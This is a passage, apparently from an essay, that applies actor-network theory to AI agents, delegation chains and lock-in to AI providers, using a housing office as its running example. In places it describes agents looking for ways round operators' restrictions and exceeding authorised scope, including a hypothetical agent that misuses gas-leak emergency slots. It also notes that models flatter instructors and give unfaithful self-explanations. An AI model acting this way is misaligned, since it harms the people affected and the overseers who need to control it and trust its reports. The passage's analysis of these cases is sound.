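Most delegation to Claude Code is brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, the length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January while the number of users was doubling. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks better models cannot fully explain it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason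 for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

Providers also influence these choices by setting the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a mode that works for longer without manual review had become the standard setting on several subscription plans. The company gave two reasons. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, which it took as a sign of habit, and auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. But most of the requests were probably harmless, so a careful user might also approve nearly all of them, and the company was testing its own product. In Akrich's terms, the provider rewrote the script, which used to include a person who checks each step. A user who wants to do that now has to change a setting.

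This makes it harder to read autonomy figures as a sign of growing trust, because people who never touch the settings now delegate more. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a design decision and need not rise with the agent's abilities. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, without running the agent. Such a score would measure how much freedom the developers built in, while Anthropic's February study measures how much of it people used.

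Latour's trade-off between skilled machines and skilled users also applies to these agents. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a novice's message typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, such as an accountant's knowledge of reconciliation rules, not programming skill. Novice sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions at intermediate level or above. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some of the link between them may come from the rating. Still, the agent seems to require users who know what a good result looks like, and those who don't get less from it.

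People may hand over more work to an agent for reasons other than trust in its reliability. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, through diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. They studied perceived agency, a person's sense of being able to act and to shape the world around them. Participants most often described a stronger sense of agency, and this had more influence than errors on whether they kept using the chatbots.

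One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It assured her several times that the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she credited it with helping her in many other ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student asked for investment advice and received a made-up figure. He said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any. People whose lives were unpredictable, with several jobs or little family support, tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains.

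These findings make it less likely that people simply hand over more as a system proves reliable. But the researchers recruited daily users, so they could learn little about people who had given up after a bad error. They also measured how capable people felt, not how much work they delegated or whether they could do more. Several participants themselves had doubts about whether they could do more. One data analyst caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was losing the ability.

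### When agents delegate to agents

An AI agent can also delegate. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from the AI company Google DeepMind, that whoever delegates a task not only splits it into parts but also assigns authority (the right to act) and responsibility for it, so somebody must be accountable for the outcome. If the housing manager lets an agent book repair crews, the agent has the authority to use up a crew's day. But if it sends the crew to the wrong flat, it can't pay compensation or lose its job, so a person or an organisation must answer for the mistake.

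In a human organisation, people who accept somebody's authority carry out a range of instructions without much thought, which management scholars call the zone of indifference. For current AI systems, according to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and standing instructions determine this zone, and a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule. This matters more as chains of delegation become longer. Suppose the manager tells one agent to deal with the worst damp first. That agent asks a second to rank the damp complaints by severity, and the second asks a third to count how often each letter mentions mould. Each request is a defensible reading of the one before and breaks no safety rule, but the tenant who wrote a single line about mould and her daughter's asthma ends up at the bottom of the ranking. Checking only the last agent's work would miss the problem, because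 its count is correct.

Small losses of meaning also add up. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving what the manager meant, and errors were independent, a chain of five handovers would preserve it only about 77% of the time. A human assistant partway down the chain might ask what the manager wanted. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to do the same when a request is technically safe but ambiguous, either by questioning it or by asking a person. They expect this to be difficult, because models tend to please whoever gives the instruction. Köbis and colleagues tested only one handover at a time, so their experiments don't show whether a longer chain would make it even easier to ask for cheating without saying so.

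Another remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose is to delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely, and otherwise to keep splitting it until somebody can. This works better for code, which can be tested automatically, than for deciding which tenant has waited too long. They accept that for small, routine tasks, checking may take more time and money than the task is worth. They report no trial of their framework.

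A chain of delegation can also end in a person. Ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to assign jobs to drivers and set their targets. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. These drivers have to follow the software's instructions all day, and they have less chance of getting around them than Latour, who could look for a mechanic to disconnect the sensor.

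Engineers have made more progress on authority than on meaning. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats each delegation as a contract between a person and an agent, and the agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. The software checks the whole chain of delegations whenever an agent tries to act. The person can limit how many times agents may pass the authority on, restrict it to certain conditions such as a region, or require several people to approve. These limits apply mainly to which data and tools an agent can reach, because constraining everything it might do is much harder.

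*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's right to trade then expires, but Alice still owns it and is accountable for it. The limit restricts how much the agent can trade, but if she asks it to buy something safe, it still has to work out what she means by "safe".

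## In what sense does an AI system act?

If Alice's agent buys the wrong shares, people will say that the agent bought them. Whether the agent literally acted depends on the definition of acting, and social scientists have never agreed on one. *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications* (Engen, Pickering and Walland, 2016) contrasts two definitions of agency. For the sociologist Anthony Giddens, agency is the capability to make a difference. For the psychologist Albert Bandura, it requires intention, forethought, and the ability to regulate and examine one's own conduct. Giddens was writing about people, but a door closer also fits the wording of his definition. It falls well short of Bandura's. Actor-network theorists needed only the weaker sense when they called a door or a scallop an actant, but their critics suspected them of implying more.

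### A rule for describing things

Callon's rule grew out of a criticism of his fellow sociologists of science. Following David Bloor, they explained the beliefs scientists now accept in the same terms as those scientists have rejected, so they stayed neutral while physicists argued about neutrinos. But they explained how the argument ended by citing social classes, interests or professional norms as if these were settled, although sociologists constantly argue about them. Callon asked observers to be as undecided about society as about nature, and to describe both in the same vocabulary. He called this generalised symmetry, and it is why he wrote of negotiating with larvae as well as with people.

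The rule applies only to description. Callon thought observers could choose their own vocabulary, provided they used it for people and things alike. He claimed that his own account was "no more, but no less valid, than any other".

Callon explains what the rule does not claim in his endnotes, where it is easy to miss. One note warns readers against anthropomorphism. The reasons for the scallops' conduct might lie in their genes or in a divine plan, but his account doesn't depend on which, because he records only how the parties defined that conduct. Another note explains that when he writes of currents thwarting an experiment, he isn't crediting them with motives, and that his vocabulary implies nothing about what such forces are like. According to Callon, the marine biologists themselves sometimes wrote as if starfish and currents had intentions, and he meant his vocabulary to distance him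 from the biologists.

Callon likewise reports what the researchers took the fishermen to want and what the fishermen did on Christmas Eve, but not what they really wanted. By following his rule, he claims less about people than sociologists usually do, without claiming more about shellfish than a biologist would.

In the housing office, an observer who follows the rule would write that the assistant left out the daughter's asthma. The observer would write the same of an official who took the complaint by phone and left out that detail. This description leaves open whether the assistant or the official meant to omit it.

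### Who can speak for a scallop?

The best-known objection comes from the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley. *Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) compares their field to the game in which children run across a road in front of cars, because each new school of sociologists gives up more common-sense certainties than the last. They thought actor-network theorists had run so far that they ended up back where they started.

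They argue that things can't report on themselves. When Callon writes that larvae refused the collectors, he relies on marine biologists, since he isn't trained to find out for himself. A sociologist who writes only about people can treat the biologists' statements as claims and ask why others came to believe them. But a sociologist who counts scallops as participants has to depend on scientists to say what the scallops did. Sociologists had spent some twenty years questioning scientists' authority to speak for nature, and on this argument symmetry gives that authority back. The argument also applies to Latour's door, because engineers know best what a hydraulic piston does.

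Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied to Collins and Yearley in the same volume. They say their critics accuse them of bringing back naturalism, in which nature itself explains what scientists come to believe, and technical determinism, in which machines determine how people live. They answer that Collins and Yearley recognise only two sources of explanation, nature and society, and so assume that anyone who stops explaining things by society must be explaining them by nature. Latour and Callon wanted to explain both nature and society. On their view, what the scallops are and what the fishermen want are settled together, as researchers lay nets, count larvae and win over delegates. The sociologist doesn't have to accept the biologists' claims, only to trace how the biologists gained the authority to settle the matter and how they lost it.

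The scallop study partly supports Collins and Yearley. Callon attributes the explanations for the empty collectors to the researchers, in their role as spokesmen for the scallops, and doesn't endorse those explanations himself. Elsewhere he is less careful, relying on the researchers' own conference paper when he reports that the tides were an obstacle to anchoring. In passages like this, Collins and Yearley are right about where his knowledge comes from. Other critics have different objections. *What has become of critique*, for example, argues that the theory is ill-suited to a world of persistent inequality and concentrated power.

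Collins and Yearley's objection is more serious for an AI system than for scallops. If an observer wants to write that the assistant left out the asthma because its training led it to favour property damage over illness, only the provider's engineers are in a good position to say whether that is true. Their employer has a stake in the answer, whereas the biologists were not selling scallops. But anyone at the housing office can submit the letter with and without the line about asthma and see what changes in the summary. Collins and Yearley could reply that whoever runs this small experiment is doing science instead of studying scientists, which is true but matters more to sociologists than to the housing office.

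A language model also creates a problem that Callon didn't have, because it can generate explanations of its own behaviour. He thought it harder to speak for things without language than for people, because a spokesman has to keep adjusting his nets and lines to find out how such things behave. If an official asks the assistant why it left out the asthma, it will produce a fluent explanation. An observer who accepts this as testimony lets the system act as its own spokesman, but the explanation is another output of the same system and may not describe how the summary came about.

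### Resistance without intention

Andrew Pickering, who edited the volume in which both papers appeared, took a position between them in his book *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). According to reading notes by Spinuzzi (2004), Pickering credits actor-network theory with the insights that human and material agency resemble each other and that they are so closely intertwined that neither makes sense alone. They resemble each other in that both involve a lot of repetition and nobody can fully predict the effects of either. People also surround machines with their own routines and tend to behave like machines when around them.

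Pickering doesn't think people and things are equal. In his account, a scientist builds something to achieve a goal, it fails to do what the scientist hoped (resistance), and the scientist then alters the thing, the goal or both (accommodation). The apparatus can resist, but it has no plan to revise. Part of his evidence is that people delegate tasks to things and never the other way round.

Spinuzzi disagreed with Pickering about delegation. He thought that tuning, Pickering's word for the mutual adjustment of people and machines, was already an example of things delegating to people. There are now plainer examples, such as the software that assigns jobs to drivers. A defender of Pickering could say that managers set up this software, so they delegate to drivers by means of a machine. This is a fair answer for a ride-hailing company. It is less convincing if a manager tells an agent to deal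 with damp in a building, the agent asks a second agent for help, and the second agent hires a surveyor the manager has never heard of. The manager's goal started the chain, but she didn't decide to delegate anything to a surveyor.

Engen and colleagues reach a similar position from the design of computer systems. They accept that machines have no intentions or motives and trace any purpose in them to their designers. But they still want a term for machines that influence people, so they treat agency as a matter of degree. It depends on which activities a participant can carry out, how open those activities are, and how far it can interact with others. A closed activity has a fixed, predictable result, while an open one leaves room for variety. A door closer performs one closed activity on whoever is in the doorway. The housing office's assistant performs an open activity, writing free text,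 but only officials read the result. An agent that can also write to tenants, book crews and message contractors has much more agency on this scale, whether or not it has intentions.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that AI owes its success to being able to complete tasks without needing to be intelligent. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without understanding dirt. He adds that people make such machines succeed by building a suitable environment around them, which he calls enveloping. The dishwasher works because it is a closed box with racks of the right shape. A housing office does something similar if it replaces letters with an online form of drop-down menus because its AI model handles them better. Pickering also wrote of people enveloping machines, but he meant that people's routines surround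 the machines.

In an earlier paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Jeff Sanders set out three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be able to interact with its environment, change its state without an outside trigger, and change the rules by which its state changes. They apply these conditions at a chosen level of abstraction, meaning the set of features the observer chooses to consider. A system can therefore be an agent to a tenant who sees only its replies and an ordinary program to an engineer who can read every step.

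Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence is easy to accept for a dishwasher but harder to accept for systems that choose their own methods for unfamiliar tasks, because many people would call that intelligence. Floridi can answer that by intelligence he means understanding, which success at a task doesn't prove. The disagreement is then largely about the meaning of "intelligence", and an observer can study how a system affects other people's decisions without settling it.

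### A fourth kind of actor

Some legal and policy writers now want to count certain AI systems as actors without settling anything about their minds. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating such systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They call this claim "functional, not ontological", meaning it concerns the role these systems play, not what they are.

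Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues derive a test for actors from the history of the company. Courts and officials came to treat companies as actors because they had to negotiate with them, regulate them and hold them to account, which didn't require anyone to believe that companies had souls. Under the test, an entity functions as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around its operations, must respond to its outputs as decisions or actions, and can't easily bypass or override it. Their examples include a bank that freezes an account when a fraud detection system raises an alarm. Markets also shape behaviour, but they don't count as actors because they have no clear boundary and no particular output that anyone could contest.

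A traffic light seems to meet all three conditions, since drivers plan around it, treat red as an order and can't override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list qualities that a traffic light mostly lacks, such as drawing on information from vast numbers of people and working in ways that even its designers can't fully interpret. These qualities make the proposal more plausible, but then they, more than the three conditions, distinguish actors from tools. The condition about bypassing is close to Emerson's idea of dependence. The same model could be an actor in an office that has no alternative to it and a tool in an office that does, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that the answer varies with context.

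Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also explain how AI systems differ from companies. After a scandal, a company can apologise, reform itself and try to win back trust. An AI system can do none of this, because it has only the authority that whoever relies on it lends it. One of their cases is the algorithm that set British school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. It marked down pupils at disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry ministers went back to teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's failure damaged the authority of the government itself. They leave who should be liable in such cases to later work.

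Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist known for her studies of people struggling with a photocopier, warns in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023) that even critics who speak of AI as a single thing make it seem more coherent and inevitable than it is. The term hides the particular techniques, data, labour and money that make up each system. In the grading example, the algorithm was a fairly simple statistical procedure that combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. England's exam regulator designed it that way to keep national grades close to those of earlier years. Saying that "AI" lost the public's trust leaves out the rankings, the past results and the regulator's aim, and the aim explains most of what happened to the pupils.

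Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that there are many AI actors that differ from one another, but their chart of which actors can check which others has only one row and one column for AI. The state and enterprises are each treated the same way, which a political scientist might also object to. Suchman's warning is closer to Callon's approach, since he never treated "the fishing industry" as one participant.

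### Do AI agents strain a theory built on doors and scallops?

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, thinks that actor-network theory suits AI agents better than it suited earlier machines. He wants criminologists to stop treating AI only as a tool for research or crime, and to study agents as participants that interact with people and with one another. He describes their agency as having computational, social and legal layers. He also takes the theory to remove the difference in kind between people and things, whereas Callon's endnotes support only using the same vocabulary for both.

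Using a single vocabulary for people and things can hide a distinction that the participants themselves rely on. Callon uses "dissidence" for both the larvae that did not attach to the collectors and the fishermen who raided the reserve. But the researchers redesigned the collectors for the larvae and started an information campaign for the fishermen. They evidently thought that the larvae would respond to different nets and the fishermen to reasons.

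William James gave a useful test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which is whether a thing finds another route when its way is blocked. Iron filings drawn to a magnet keep pressing against a card placed in between, but Romeo, kept from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds a way round. The currents in the bay are like the filings, since they don't follow the lines if the researchers move them. So is Latour's door closer, which pushes against a wedge for as long as the wedge is there. The fishermen who got past the concrete belt are more like Romeo.

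A goal-directed AI agent often behaves like Romeo. If one route to its goal is closed, it may try another that nobody mentioned, whereas a door closer has only one route. This is the main difficulty for the theory, because Latour's machines carry out their engineers' programme of action and users look for ways round it. An AI agent may itself look for a way round its operator's restrictions. In 2026 AI companies reported several cases of agents exceeding the scope people had authorised.

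Finding another route doesn't prove that the agent wants anything, since a satnav also finds a way round a closed road. Breaking a rule doesn't show persistence either. Campedelli cites an agent that bought illegal goods online in 2015, but that program, made by a Swiss art group, chose its purchases at random. He sensibly defines deviant behaviour by machines as a departure from technical, social or normative expectations, which an observer can record without identifying a motive.

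Engen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that machines have no self-generated intentions, a claim that is now harder to apply. Alice sets the goal, but her agent may break it into steps that neither she nor its developers thought of. The claim still describes her agent if "self-generated" refers to the goal, but may not if the term refers to the steps. The rule of symmetry doesn't help to decide whether those steps amount to intentions.

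Even so, symmetry remains useful as a method. In the cheating experiments, people delegated to both human and machine agents, and Köbis and his colleagues counted dishonest reports in the same way for both. This let them find that the human agents refused more often without having assumed it. The theory needs an addition for AI agents more than it needs replacing. An observer should block a route and note what each participant does next, whether it is a door, an official or an AI agent.

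### What an observer would write down

Suppose the housing manager tells an agent to get every severe damp case inspected by Friday. The ordinary appointments are full, but the booking software still shows two emergency slots, which the office keeps for gas leaks. The agent books damp cases into both and labels them emergencies. An observer would record something different under each position.

| Position | What the observer records |
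|---|---|
| Callon | What the manager, the agent, the booking software and the repair crew each did, in one vocabulary and with no motives |
| Collins and Yearley | What the manager, the officials and the provider's engineers each say the agent did, and whose version the office comes to believe |
| Pickering | What the manager was trying to achieve, how the bookings got in her way, and whether she then changed the instruction or the goal |
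| Floridi | What the agent responded to, what it did unprompted and whether it completed the task, with no entry for understanding |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Whether the crew treated the bookings as decisions, and whether anyone could easily have overruled them |
| Suchman | The model version, the wording of the instruction, the software's "emergency" label, the staffing that left no ordinary slots, and who chose each of them |

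Most of Callon's entry would come from the booking log. Suchman's would also need the contract, the instruction and a conversation with whoever plans the crews' week. The observer should also record whether the agent tried for an ordinary appointment first, and what it does once the manager closes the emergency slots to it. If it stops and reports that it can't meet the deadline, closing the slots has solved the problem. If it cancels somebody else's appointment to make room, the manager has to change the instruction or what the agent is able to do.

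## How does a widely used AI system become hard to replace?

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, every week, and over 100 million pay for it. OpenAI gave these figures at a press briefing in December 2026 (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed one billion users in October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026), but Google counts anyone who uses it at least once a month. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it sold shares to the public in November. All these counts come from the companies themselves.

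Businesses have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the survey. Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated an average over six surveys of about 41% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23% for those with one to four. Use also varies by industry. In May, about 40% of information firms used AI but only about 14% of retailers, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

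The wording of the question also affects the reported share. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes to that question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. The broader question then produced a jump to about 18%. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering that they did not know then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, although *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK) notes that nobody has shown the new name to be the cause. The share answering yes barely changed and was 25.0% by 1 November.

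These figures show how many people and firms use AI, but not what they would lose without it. A firm that once asked a chatbot to word an advert counts the same in the Census as one that runs its claims department on AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

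### How an actor grows by closing boxes

Latour and Callon's *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* explains how an actor gets big enough to be hard to dislodge. The actor turns settled links into black boxes, so that nobody has to negotiate them again, and then builds further links on top. The paper compares human societies with troops of baboons, which have little besides their own bodies to hold their relations in place and so have to keep re-establishing who ranks above whom. Humans also have walls, contracts and uniforms, which last after an interaction ends.

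Their example of a struggle between large actors is a French plan for electric cars in the early 1970s. Électricité de France, the state electricity company, argued that the petrol car was finished and that the carmaker Renault should build only the bodies for its electric successor. The plan relied on assumptions about such things as what batteries could do and what drivers would want. Renault's engineers questioned these assumptions one by one, and the plan collapsed.

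In the housing office, the AI assistant's summaries might begin as a convenience. The office then designs its priority list around the format of the summaries, the repair crews' rota around the priority list, and next year's budget around the rota. Each step makes the assistant harder to replace, even if it gets no better. To remove it, the manager would have to reopen all these decisions, and people who depend on the rota would object even if they had never seen a summary.

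### Irreversibility and momentum

Callon's *Techno-economic Networks and Irreversibility* (1991) defines the irreversibility of a translation by how impossible it has become to go back to when it was one option among several, and by how far it determines later translations. The housing office can still go back if its old procedure for reading letters still exists and somebody remembers it. The assistant determines later translations if the office will now buy only booking software that accepts the assistant's summaries.

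Callon attributes much of the difficulty of replacing a system to standards. Once a summary always has the same five fields, other software can rely on them, and a rival product that produces only four will not fit, even if those four are better. But if every supplier produces the same five fields, switching suppliers becomes easier, although the format itself becomes harder to change.

The historian of technology Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how people can shape a young system fairly easily, but find an old one harder to change because it has acquired plant, debt, trained staff and organisations whose purpose is to keep it going. His early case was the German chemical industry. Its engineers learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, then looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, first methanol and then petrol from coal. When cheap oil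 made the petrol unprofitable, the chemical company IG Farben kept the process and turned to the state for support. In 1933 it reached an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed the petrol's price.

AI providers are taking on mass of this kind. Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, and the company owes most of it regardless of demand. A company with such obligations has strong reasons to find new uses for its systems, as the chemists did. However, most of these servers could run a competitor's models, so the spending gives more momentum to AI in general than to Claude.

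Hughes thought that a system's momentum could be overcome, but seldom by changing only one component. American carmakers turned to smaller, more efficient cars after the oil embargo of 1973, when fuel prices, regulators and customers all put pressure on them at once.

### When a tool becomes infrastructure

Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder (1996) studied a computer system built for biologists who work on a worm. The biologists had helped shape the system and liked it, but many had trouble connecting or found that it didn't fit the rest of their work. Star and Ruhleder concluded that infrastructure is a relation between a technology and people's practices. For example, water pipes are infrastructure to a cook, but a plumber's job is to work on them. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) lists the eight properties that Star and Ruhleder gave infrastructure,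 and the table applies them to the housing office.

| Property of infrastructure | What it would look like in the housing office |
|---|---|
| Embedded in other arrangements | The assistant runs inside the case software, and the office can't cancel it separately |
| Transparent in use | Officials don't have to set it up again for each letter |
| Wide in reach | Every branch uses it for every kind of complaint |
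| Learned as part of membership | New officials pick it up from colleagues in their first week |
| Linked to conventions of practice | Officials phrase their own notes the way it does |
| Embodies standards | Its categories of urgency are those of the monthly report |
| Built on an installed base | It inherits the character limit of the old case software |
| Visible when it breaks down | Staff first discuss it on the morning it fails |

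Riva thinks that search engines, recommendation systems and language models already have the classic properties of infrastructure. He proposes testing how much people rely on them by letting people get used to AI that filters information for them and then taking it away. His paper describes imagined scenarios and reports no results.

A Goldman Sachs survey suggests that most small American firms that use AI could stop without rebuilding much. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of the 2,473 owners surveyed used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports from the same survey that 73% of users relied on free tools or spent less than $100 a month. The owners had all been through the bank's training programme and were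 probably keener on new methods than most, so AI may be even less integrated into other small firms.

### Arthur's model of two competing products

None of these accounts predicts which of two similar products will become entrenched. The economist W. Brian Arthur addressed this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, users arrive one at a time in random order, choose product A or product B, and keep it. Each product is worth more to a new user the more people have already adopted it. Type R users have a natural preference for A and type S users for B:

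| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R user | 10 + n(A) | 8 + n(B) |
| Type S user | 8 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |

Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already chosen each product. At the start both are zero, so everyone follows their own taste. A type S user will choose A only if

8 + n(A) > 10 + n(B), which means n(A) − n(B) > 2

Type R users choose A anyway when it leads by more than 2, so at that point everyone chooses A. Each new user then widens the lead, so all later users choose A too. By the same reasoning, everyone chooses B once B leads by more than 2.

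Suppose the first seven users arrive in the order R, S, R, R, S, R, R. Type R prefers A and type S prefers B, so A has five users and B has two. The eighth user is type S. She values A at 8 and B at 10, plus 1 for each existing user, so she gets 13 from A and 12 from B. She chooses A despite preferring B itself, and so does everyone after her. If the two types are equally common and arrive in random order, the lead changes like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. On average, it takes nine users for one product to get ahead by three, and A and B are equally likely to do so. Someone who knew everything about the products and the users except their order of arrival could not predict which product would win.

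The outcome can also be bad. If the first three users happen to be type R and the next 97 are type S, all 100 choose A. If they had all chosen B, the 97 would each have been better off by 2 and the three each worse off by 2. Once A has a large lead, a modest improvement to B is not enough to win new users. If A leads by 100, B must improve by more than 98 to win the next type S user and by more than 102 to win a type R user.

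Whether and how quickly one product captures the market depends on how much each earlier adopter adds to its value for later users. If each adds only 0.01 instead of 1, A has to lead by more than 200 users before every later user chooses it, and this takes about 40,000 users on average instead of nine. If earlier adopters add nothing, neither product ever captures the market.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that bad lock-in is common. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they challenged the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that the evidence for a superior rival layout was weak and came partly from tests involving the rival's inventor. They also thought that the seller of a much better product has a strong reason to help customers with the cost of switching. In Arthur's model, users never get such an offer because each chooses only once.

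AI assistants fit the model only loosely, because a chatbot would summarise a letter just as well if it had one customer, whereas a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Other people's use helps indirectly, by paying for better AI and by encouraging other companies to connect their software. A customer's own past use probably matters more. If n(A) counts the tasks that one office has already set up with A, half the offices can become stuck with A and the other half with B. A national survey would then show a market that looks competitive, even though customers can't easily switch.

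### What ties an organisation to its AI system

Integration usually takes the most work. Somebody has to connect the model to the office's software, decide what it may access, write its instructions and test the results. Another model may need different instructions, and the office has to repeat the tests because the new model may make different mistakes.

Suppose that moving to a rival would take the housing office 200 hours: 80 to reconnect the booking software, 60 to rewrite and test the instructions, and 60 to retrain twenty officials for three hours each. If the rival saved five more hours a month than the current system, the office would need 40 months to recover that time, and the rival's advantage may have disappeared by then. If the office had one gateway to several models, as Shopify has, and kept its instructions and test letters in order, the move might take only 20 hours, which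 the office would recover in four months. Much of the difficulty of switching therefore depends on how the office set up its system.

Stored data and permissions also make an AI system harder to replace. OpenAI's "dots" are agents that run continuously and watch a user's connected email and calendar. With permission, they can also sign in to websites with the user's passwords and, for some American subscribers, make payments that the user confirms. Someone who replaces a dot has to grant these permissions again to an agent that doesn't know their habits. Mediasat reports that dots are on by default for organisations with an Enterprise subscription, at no extra cost until mid-January 2027. Each account that staff connect makes the dots harder to replace.

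Employees' habits can also make a product hard for their organisation to replace. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes people who like Claude becoming advocates for it at work, so that its use spreads to their team and eventually to the whole organisation. By the time a manager signs a contract, many of the staff may already have learned one product's quirks, and choosing a rival would mean paying to retrain them. Anthropic wrote the prospectus to attract investors, but employees are likely to resist losing a tool they chose themselves.

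### When people lose the skill

Doing the work by hand again is the only alternative to an AI system that doesn't depend on a competitor, but it requires people to stay good at the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI.

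The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

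The study does not prove that the doctors lost skill. They were not randomly assigned to work with AI or have no exposure to it, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The centres' total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, but if the software helped and nothing else had changed, that rate should have been above the original 28.4%. Either the patients or the working conditions were different, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the software's help. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect grows or whether a few weeks of unaided practice would reverse it.

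Software that draws boxes on a video is also very different from a chatbot that reads complaints, but the possible mechanism is general, since people who expect help may look less carefully. If the housing office's officials become worse at finding the urgent line in a long letter, work that took 100 hours a month before the assistant came might take 130 without it. Dependence would then grow by 30 hours a month although the assistant had not changed. The officials might not notice unless they worked without it.

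### Evidence that customers can move

Customers of the main providers change models often. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter described in its prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. The lead among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has also changed repeatedly. A customer who adopts a new Claude model keeps the same provider, which is much less trouble than moving to a rival.

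Anthropic's sales suggest that some customers will leave a provider, or at least buy less from it. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models slipped in quality relative to its competitors'. If so, lock-in was too weak to prevent the slowdown, but he also mentions claims that business is slower in summer.

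Another figure in the prospectus is weaker evidence for lock-in than it looks. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900, even after allowing for those who cut back or left. Customers whose use is growing so fast have little reason to leave yet, so the figure doesn't show whether they could. It also doesn't show what the same customers were spending with OpenAI or Google.

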